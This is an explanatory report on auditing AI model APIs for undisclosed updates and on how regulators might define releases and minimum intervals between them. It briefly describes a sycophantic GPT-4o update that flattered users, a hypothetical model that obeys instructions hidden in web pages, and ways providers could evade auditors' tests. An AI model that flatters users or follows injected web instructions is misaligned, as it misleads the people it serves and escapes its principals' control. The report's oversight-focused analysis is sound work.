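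Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference model returns "blue" and "red" equally often, while the API returns "blue" 90 per cent of the time and "red" 10 per cent. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.5, two from the API with probability 0.82, and one answer from each with probability 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the API had also returned "blue" half the time, the distance would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

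With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, this test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. (A watermark slightly biases a model's choice of words so that someone can later identify the text.) It did much worse when they only reduced the precision of the weights from 32 bits to 16. The test can also detect some updates that use little compute. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

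In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested four versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, as served by nine companies. Eleven of the 31 endpoints (each one model served by one company) did not match Meta's weights. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The researchers used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for these tests, so most of the 11 mismatches are unlikely to be due to chance. But a mismatch doesn't establish the cause, which could be compressed weights or just a badly implemented setting. Liang also co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and reported that they had not shared their results with any of the companies before publication.

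The researchers could use Meta's public weights as a reference. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, an outsider's best reference is usually what the same API returned last month. The outsider has to have collected those answers before the update, and can learn only that something has changed since then.

### Cheaper tests

Detecting an update promptly requires frequent checks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly model equality testing would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. The paper's own method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It relies on the fact that some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. The auditor averages these over many requests and checks whether the averages have changed. In laboratory tests, this method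 detected a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This is modest evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise not to alter pinned versions, because the researchers counted only large jumps to avoid false alarms. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

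In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) designed a test that needs only ordinary text, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. The test uses the lowest temperature, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Most prompts then get the same first token every time, but for a few "border inputs" two tokens are almost tied for most likely, and the model switches between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The auditor finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. If the answers to these prompts later stop varying, the model has probably changed.

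This method found border inputs on up to 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another twice its size. The researchers left out expensive endpoints, so the results provide little evidence about the flagship models that regulators care about most.

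Other tests compare longer or more varied samples. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence across checks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a model picks from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which items they pick most often. The paper reports results for 16 models, including closed ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

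The table gives AUC for two of the methods. AUC is the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two figures come from different sets of models.

| Method | Requests | Reported cost | Accuracy in controlled tests | Obstacle with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 per audit | Under $1 per audit | Median power of 77.4 per cent, with 5 per cent false alarms | Needs answers from before the change |
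| Log-probability tracking | 1 an hour | $0.14 a year | AUC of 0.915 | Most APIs do not return log probabilities |
| Border inputs | 15 per check | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.9 | Fails if the API hides the start of the model's reasoning |
| Stability Monitor | 800 per check | Not stated | Caught every test change at the next check, except a small temperature change that took 18 | Needs answers from before the change |
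| Choices from short lists | 250 per audit | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | High detection rates, with 5 per cent nominal false alarms | Needs an endpoint the auditor already trusts |

The last obstacle is more serious than it looks, because the test by Miao and colleagues uses the developer's own API as the trusted reference. That makes sense for checking resellers, as the test was designed to do, but a regulator enforcing a timing rule would suspect the developer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with an authentic copy of the model running on the auditor's own machine, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

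An alarm also doesn't mean that the developer has updated the model. In December 2025 Stability Monitor detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration could trigger an alarm even when the model stayed the same. This is sometimes useful, since an auditor may want to detect a new system prompt. But the most sensitive tests will also react to changes that no sensible rule would count as a release.

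A pass is weak evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, used model equality testing and warned against treating a pass as certification of faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A request to pick a colour, for example, would not trigger a safety filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. An auditor would have to send prohibited requests to detect that a developer had weakened the filter, and might lose the account for doing so. Providers could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send them to the old version.

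### Finding a 1 per cent A/B test

Suppose a developer gives a new version to a random 1 per cent of accounts. An auditor with one account has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. With n independent accounts, the chance that at least one is in the test is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a developer tests a change on a random 1 per cent of accounts, an auditor would need 69 accounts for a 50 per cent chance that at least one is included in the test, and 299 for a 95 per cent chance. For a test on 0.1 per cent of accounts, the auditor would need about ten times as many.

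An auditor whose account receives the new version must still recognise that the answers are different. If the statistical test has a power of 77.4 per cent, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the auditor needs 386 accounts rather than 299 for a 95 per cent chance of both receiving the new version and detecting it.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Among 299 accounts, about 3 will have the new version. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will also flag about 15 of the others, so most of the flagged accounts will be false alarms. The auditor can test the flagged accounts again with fresh answers, which should reduce the 15 false alarms to about 1. At 250 answers per account, the first round alone takes about 75,000 answers.

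An auditor with this many accounts doesn't need answers from before the test began, because nearly all the accounts will have the old version and can serve as the reference. This works only if the accounts are otherwise alike. ChatGPT's memory, for instance, can make two accounts answer differently even when the same model serves both.

The calculation also assumes that the developer picks accounts at random from the whole population. If the developer tests a version only on paying users in Brazil, 299 free accounts in Germany have no chance of receiving it. Accounts that share an address or a payment card may be put in the same group, and would then not be independent.

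Some developers may instead assign each request separately, so that every account gets the new version 1 per cent of the time, which Miao and colleagues call mixed routing. An auditor then needs only one account, but the pattern of answers it receives shifts only a hundredth as far as it would after a full switch. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples, so an audit that needs 250 requests for a full switch would need about 2.5 million. At the costs Miao and colleagues reported, that would be roughly $30 to $480. A regulator could easily afford this, but the developer might well notice the traffic.

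### What a developer's records would add

A developer can record when an A/B test started and which prompt it changed, so it doesn't need statistics to find out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers with public APIs disclose about changes after launch. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering customers was the one the developer had tested. Some scores may be debatable because one researcher did all the scoring and the other checked the evidence. However, they searched for counterexamples whenever all nine developers scored zero.

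All nine used version identifiers, but only two published a list matching each alias to the dated version behind it. From May 2024, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while replacing the model behind it more than once. A dated identifier shows which version the developer claims to be serving but does not prove the claim, and it usually does not show which system prompt or filters are in use.

A dated changelog can cover prompts and filters as well as weights. Auditors can also use it to ask the developer about an alarm on a day with no entry. But the developer decides what to include and can add an entry late, as OpenAI did with a change to GPT-5.2's thinking time. Someone should also keep copies of the changelog, since a company can edit its own web page. Abraham and Bucknall used archived copies from up to a year earlier.

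A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, is harder to falsify. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and for modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer could give a regulator the hash of the weights it tested without revealing the weights themselves. An inspector could later calculate the hash of the file on the developer's servers and check whether the two match.

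A matching hash proves that the files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show how much has changed. Correcting one weight, retraining the whole model and compressing the same model to run on cheaper chips all produce a new hash. A hash of the weights doesn't detect changes to prompts, filters, tools or routing. The developer could cover these by hashing them too, along with settings such as thinking time. A regulator that collected only weight hashes would have missed most of the confirmed cases described earlier.

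Even a complete set of hashes doesn't prove that those files produced a customer's answer. Cryptographic methods can prove this, but they are slow and need the developer's cooperation. In 2025 Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported that one method took several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a chatbot. They also cited a much faster alternative that still needs the provider's cooperation.

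Deployment logs are the most useful record for a timing rule. A good log would show which combination of weights, prompt and filters served what share of users at each moment, including the start date and size of every A/B test. A log would have recorded the routing change that made Claude worse in August 2025, though not that the change was a mistake. The main weakness is that the developer writes the log. A regulator could compare it with dated samples of the model's answers that outsiders had collected. If the answers clearly changed on a day when the log shows no change to the system, that would suggest the developer had made an error or lied.

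Regulators also need the power to demand these records. The European Commission can already request information, but a company can't provide records it never kept, and SB 53 does not require a log of every change. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking by outsiders, and the paper proposed legal protection for testing in the public interest.

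Records and outside tests work better together. A regulator could have the developer run the approved weights, prompt and filters on a supervised machine, where the regulator could check their hashes. The regulator could then use model equality testing to compare the public service with that machine. This would give it a trusted reference for a closed model without requiring the developer to hand over its weights. To detect a weakened filter, the regulator would have to include prohibited requests among the prompts, and it could arrange for its accounts not to be closed for sending them.

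## The definitions applied to one sequence of updates

A regulator with a complete record of every change would still have to decide which changes count as releases. The five definitions give different answers, and the differences are easiest to see on a single series of events. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP for a chatbot with 100 million users, and the following happens in 2027:

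1. On 1 February, staff start using the model to write the company's code.
2. On 1 March, twenty companies, one of them German, get a preview for use in their own work.
3. On 15 March, a random 1 per cent of chatbot users get the model in an A/B test without being told.
4. On 1 April, the developer launches the model for everyone.
5. On 20 May, a behaviour update replaces the weights to make the model friendlier. It takes 3×10²³ FLOP, or 0.1 per cent of the original compute.
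6. On 10 June, a new line in the system prompt tells the model to refuse fewer questions about computer security.
7. On 1 July, the model gets a tool for operating the user's computer.
8. On 6 July, the developer finds that the friendlier model too readily obeys instructions hidden in web pages. It restores the April weights but keeps the new prompt and tool.

In the table, "catches" means the event starts a duty. "Misses" means it doesn't, sometimes because an earlier event already started one. The compute, modification and material-change columns also count the first supply of the original model, since those tests apply only to what happens afterwards. The last column counts the first time staff use a new checkpoint for company work.

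| Event | First supply to any outsider | Compute above a third of the original | Substantial modification | Material change in risk | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Misses | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Catches |
| Limited preview | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| 1 per cent A/B test | Misses | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Misses |
| General launch | Misses | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Misses |
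| Behaviour update | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Uncertain | Catches |
| System prompt change | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Uncertain | Misses |
| New tool | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Catches | Misses |
| Emergency rollback | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Uncertain | Misses |

No event starts a duty under all five definitions. The general launch, which most people would call the release, doesn't clearly start one under any of them, because the preview or internal use came first. A rule based on supply to the public, like China's, would cover the launch but not the preview. If the developer had skipped the preview, the A/B test would have been the first supply, and the developer could have argued that SB 53's exception for evaluation covered the test.

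The compute column matches the first-supply column because none of these updates uses close to a third of the original compute. The EU's April 2025 draft would have applied its general duties to the behaviour update.

The material-change column has the most uncertain cells because the answers depend heavily on what the developer wrote in its risk report. If the report was written for twenty vetted customers, giving the model to a million unvetted users undermines it. If the report already covered a general launch, neither the A/B test nor the launch requires anything new. Internal use is uncertain because companies choose their own points for light testing. The new tool is the clearest case, since the EU's Code of Practice lists additional tools as a possible ground for reassessment, and control of a computer greatly extends what a model can do.

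The behaviour update looks serious in hindsight, but on 20 May the developer thought it was only changing the model's tone. Whether the prompt change is a substantial modification depends on whether a prompt is part of the model, which SB 53 doesn't settle.

The rollback is hard to classify. The developer assessed the April weights before launch, but not with the June prompt or the July tool. The combination that users get on 6 July is new, and possibly nobody has tested it.

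### A 90-day minimum interval

A rule requiring at least 90 days between releases would change nothing under the first-supply and compute definitions, because nothing after 1 March counts as a release under them. If the behaviour update and the tool both count as substantial modifications, the update would have to wait until 30 May and the tool until 28 August.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and finished rolling out the sycophantic update on 25 April 2025, 347 days later. By its own count, it made five major updates in that time, about one every 69 days. A 90-day rule would have allowed at most three, on days 90, 180 and 270 at the earliest, because the next possible date, day 360, was 8 May 2025.

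This calculation assumes that the interval is counted from the launch, that each major update counts as a release, that nothing else does, and that the interval applies to each model separately. The last two assumptions matter a lot. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company introduced canvas, a workspace for writing and coding, in October 2024 and had trained GPT-4o to use it. That could easily count as another release. OpenAI also launched GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 during the same period. If the interval applied to the whole company, all of these would have had to share the same three dates.

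The release notes list six general updates rather than five. If OpenAI had kept to its actual dates but held back any update that came too soon after the last one released, it would have released the updates of 12 August, 20 November and 27 March, but not those of 3 September, 29 January and 25 April. The earliest it could have released the April update is 25 June 2025.

Two more months might have spared users the sycophantic model, but only if someone had used the time to look for the problem, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

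Unlike a minimum interval between versions, a waiting period for each version delays updates without reducing their number. Suppose OpenAI had to hold every GPT-4o update for 90 days after finishing it, and had finished each one on the day it actually shipped. By 25 April 2025 only three of the six would have reached users, the same number as under the minimum interval, but the other three would have followed at their original spacing, each 90 days late. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed is also a waiting period for each version, except that it restricts the use of a model to improve later ones.

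### Rollbacks and urgent fixes

If a minimum interval had covered every change and the April update had still gone out on 25 April, the next change would not have been permitted until 24 July. OpenAI edited the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the old version of the model on 28 April, so the rule would have delayed both repairs by about 12 weeks. OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off in the meantime, unless the rule also treated withdrawal as a change, but that would have been a drastic response to excessive flattery.

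Any sensible interval therefore needs an exemption for rollbacks. The exemption can be narrow, because a regulator can compare the hash of the restored weights with that of the version users had before. It should also require the developer to restore the earlier prompt, filters and tools. In the 2027 sequence, the developer would qualify if it removed the new prompt line and the new tool along with the friendlier weights. To keep the prompt line or the tool, it would need permission for a combination it had not yet assessed.

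A newly trained fix can't qualify as a rollback, since no earlier version exists. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggested a procedure for models used inside the company that could be adapted to such fixes. An auditor may authorise early use of one named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision within a set number of days. Naming the checkpoint stops a developer from using one emergency to release a series of improvements.

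The rule must also specify whether the 90-day wait restarts after a rollback. If the developer can replace a withdrawn update at once, it can release one version after another and withdraw the failures, in effect testing them on the public. If it has to wait another 90 days, it has a reason to leave a mediocre update in place. A compromise would allow an early replacement only after an outside evaluator has tested it for the fault that caused the withdrawal.

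### Four disagreements and the evidence for each

The table reflects four disagreements about what should count.

One question is whether giving a few people access to a model counts as releasing it. The answer depends on whether harm grows with the number of users, as it does when a model flatters them but not necessarily when it helps someone hack. Incident reports could help settle this if they recorded whether the person responsible got access through a preview, a test or a general launch. If vetted preview customers were rarely involved in serious incidents over several years, exempting small previews would look reasonable, unless developers had previewed only their safer models.

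The definitions also disagree on whether the developer may judge the size of a change. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, it kept the name, although the new version reached second place on LM Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Willison (2025) thought the upgrade sounded significant and called the announcement "a somewhat frustrating way to announce a new model", because the release notes amounted to one post on X. The ranking reflects what users like rather than what is dangerous, so it doesn't show that OpenAI missed a risk. For a better test, outside evaluators could take a random sample of the updates that a developer had logged as minor and run safety tests on the versions before and after each one. If they almost never found a material change, legislators could leave the first judgement to developers.

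People also disagree about whether to add small changes together. A regulator could study this by running the same tests on every version of a model and comparing each version with both its predecessor and the launch version. If small changes mostly cancelled out, adding them up would make little difference. Changes in capability probably don't cancel out, since developers try to improve their models with each update. Behaviour may drift in either direction, so the regulator would need to measure it separately.

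Whether a rule should begin at internal use depends largely on how much a new model speeds up work on the next one. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If that is right, a rule that begins at public launch misses an important factor in the pace of development.

A short internal wait would not necessarily slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median delay to the full automation of AI research was about two months, compared with about two weeks for Anthropic's 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence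 by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They attribute this to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Both figures are forecasts from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's figure for the longer wait assumes the rule applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect could be smaller.

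Anthropic's experiment could provide better evidence if the company published how quickly its research progressed during and after each 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days.

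### Combined rules

Legislators can combine definitions from different columns of the table. Similarly, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that a law can define that term by combining technical inputs, measures of capability and the context of deployment.

The most useful combination is to log every change but delay only the material ones. annawang's proposal does this for internal use. The developer files each checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then waits before using the checkpoint for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply only to a family of models in which at least one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claims to be outside the rule would pay a penalty.

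The proposal also limits cumulative change. It compares each family with the last model to complete a wait, rather than with the previous checkpoint, so a series of small gains will eventually trigger the rule. annawang decided against blocking the training of the next checkpoint during the wait, partly because blocking it would lead developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Someone must still decide what "substantially more capable" means, which can't be determined from a hash. Because the rule triggers on capability, it would not on its own have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o.

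A deployment lag is another way to limit cumulative gains, and it does not require defining a new model. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, considered a rule under which AI research may use only models at least a set number of months old, or AIs no more capable than those the company trained that long ago. Under the capability version, renaming a checkpoint or splitting an update into ten parts gains the developer nothing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, floated a lag of nine months, much longer than anything Anthropic has adopted. elifland and romeo distinguish lags that apply only to internal use from lags that also cover outside release, and only the second kind acts as a release rule.

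Legislators could also set limits by number of users and length of exposure. Suppose a new version may accumulate one million person-days of use before a full assessment is due. If each of the twenty preview companies gives the model to 500 staff, the preview can run for 100 days. The A/B test on a million people reaches the limit on its first day. This gives a sensible result in both cases without anyone having to decide what the developer intended. The limit would need an exception for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need only one day of access to cause harm. Nobody prominent appears to have proposed such a limit for AI models.

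A fixed calendar removes the need to measure intervals. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a forum proposal, would give a regulator six months to evaluate models of a new size. On 31 December each year, the regulator would approve those that passed. But the thresholds depend on size, so the proposal seems to do little about later post-training. It would also concentrate launches on one day, when many of the people who might have to deal with a problem are on holiday.

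Alternatively, a law could regulate large developers rather than models or uses, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued frontier AI law should. This would simplify audits and record-keeping, since a company is covered however often it updates its products, but a minimum interval would still have to be counted from some event.

None of these combinations is close to becoming law in the United States. In a November 2026 overview titled *United States*, the lawyer Tam mentions bipartisan bills in Congress that would require evaluations before deployment, but none had passed.

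### The case against any minimum interval

An exemption for emergencies would not cover useful fixes that are less urgent. On 3 October 2025, 57 days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise and support people in distress more reliably. The company had consulted mental health experts, and nothing in its announcement suggests an emergency. Under a 90-day rule, OpenAI would have had to wait until 5 November to release the update. It didn't publish how many people the update helped, but for a product this widely used, delaying a real improvement by a month is a serious drawback. A broader exemption for "safety improvements" would avoid the delay, but developers would describe many updates that way.

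A minimum interval also encourages developers to put more changes into each update. OpenAI believes that the April 2025 changes looked beneficial separately but caused sycophancy together. Small updates don't prevent such interactions, because changes accumulate in the model either way, but they make it easier to find the cause and undo it. With three updates a year instead of five, each would contain more changes, and a rollback would remove more good changes along with the bad.

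If previews don't count as releases, developers will offer more previews. They already use the word broadly. OpenAI made o1-preview available to Plus and Team subscribers in September 2024, and launched GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" for everyone on its Pro plan. Counting all outside access as a release would close that loophole, but developers would be reluctant to let a hospital try a model for a week if that used up their only release of the quarter.

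Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, offers a more formal objection to mandatory delays. In the paper's model, two firms develop competing AI systems, quality improves with time, and whoever releases first gets more than half the market. Competition makes both firms release at time t*, earlier than would be best for society. The regulator then requires each firm to announce that its system is finished and wait Δ before releasing it, and the firm can't improve the system during the wait. To avoid releasing later than its rival, each firm announces at t* − Δ. Both systems still come out at t*, but with Δ less development time.

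Suppose the release time t* is 12 months, the delay Δ is 3 months, and quality after t months of development is 1 − e^(−0.1t), where 1 is the best possible. Without the delay, the firms release their systems at a quality of about 0.70. With the delay, they freeze their systems after nine months, at a quality of about 0.59. In Qi's model, any positive delay makes society worse off, but a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome.

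The argument is a good warning against freezing a model too early, but it does not apply directly to a minimum interval, because a developer waiting 90 days between releases can keep improving the next version. Qi also assumes that higher quality always means less harm, which is doubtful when quality includes skill at hacking. Qi's model leaves out anything a regulator or the public might learn during the wait. The paper is a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete" and has not been peer reviewed.

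Developers may also respond by leaving a market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that 11 per cent of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026 reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for the UK. Companies delay launches for many reasons, so this gap does not measure the effect of EU rules, but a strict interval in one jurisdiction would give companies another reason to delay or skip a launch there.

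The most common political objection is that slower American releases would help Chinese developers catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that release delays would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it, because Chinese companies learn a lot from models that American companies release. It estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. On this argument, holding a model back for six months also deprives them of about six months of new models to learn from. These figures are rough, and the argument works only if development continues during the delay, so it is least useful to people who want a delay to slow development itself.
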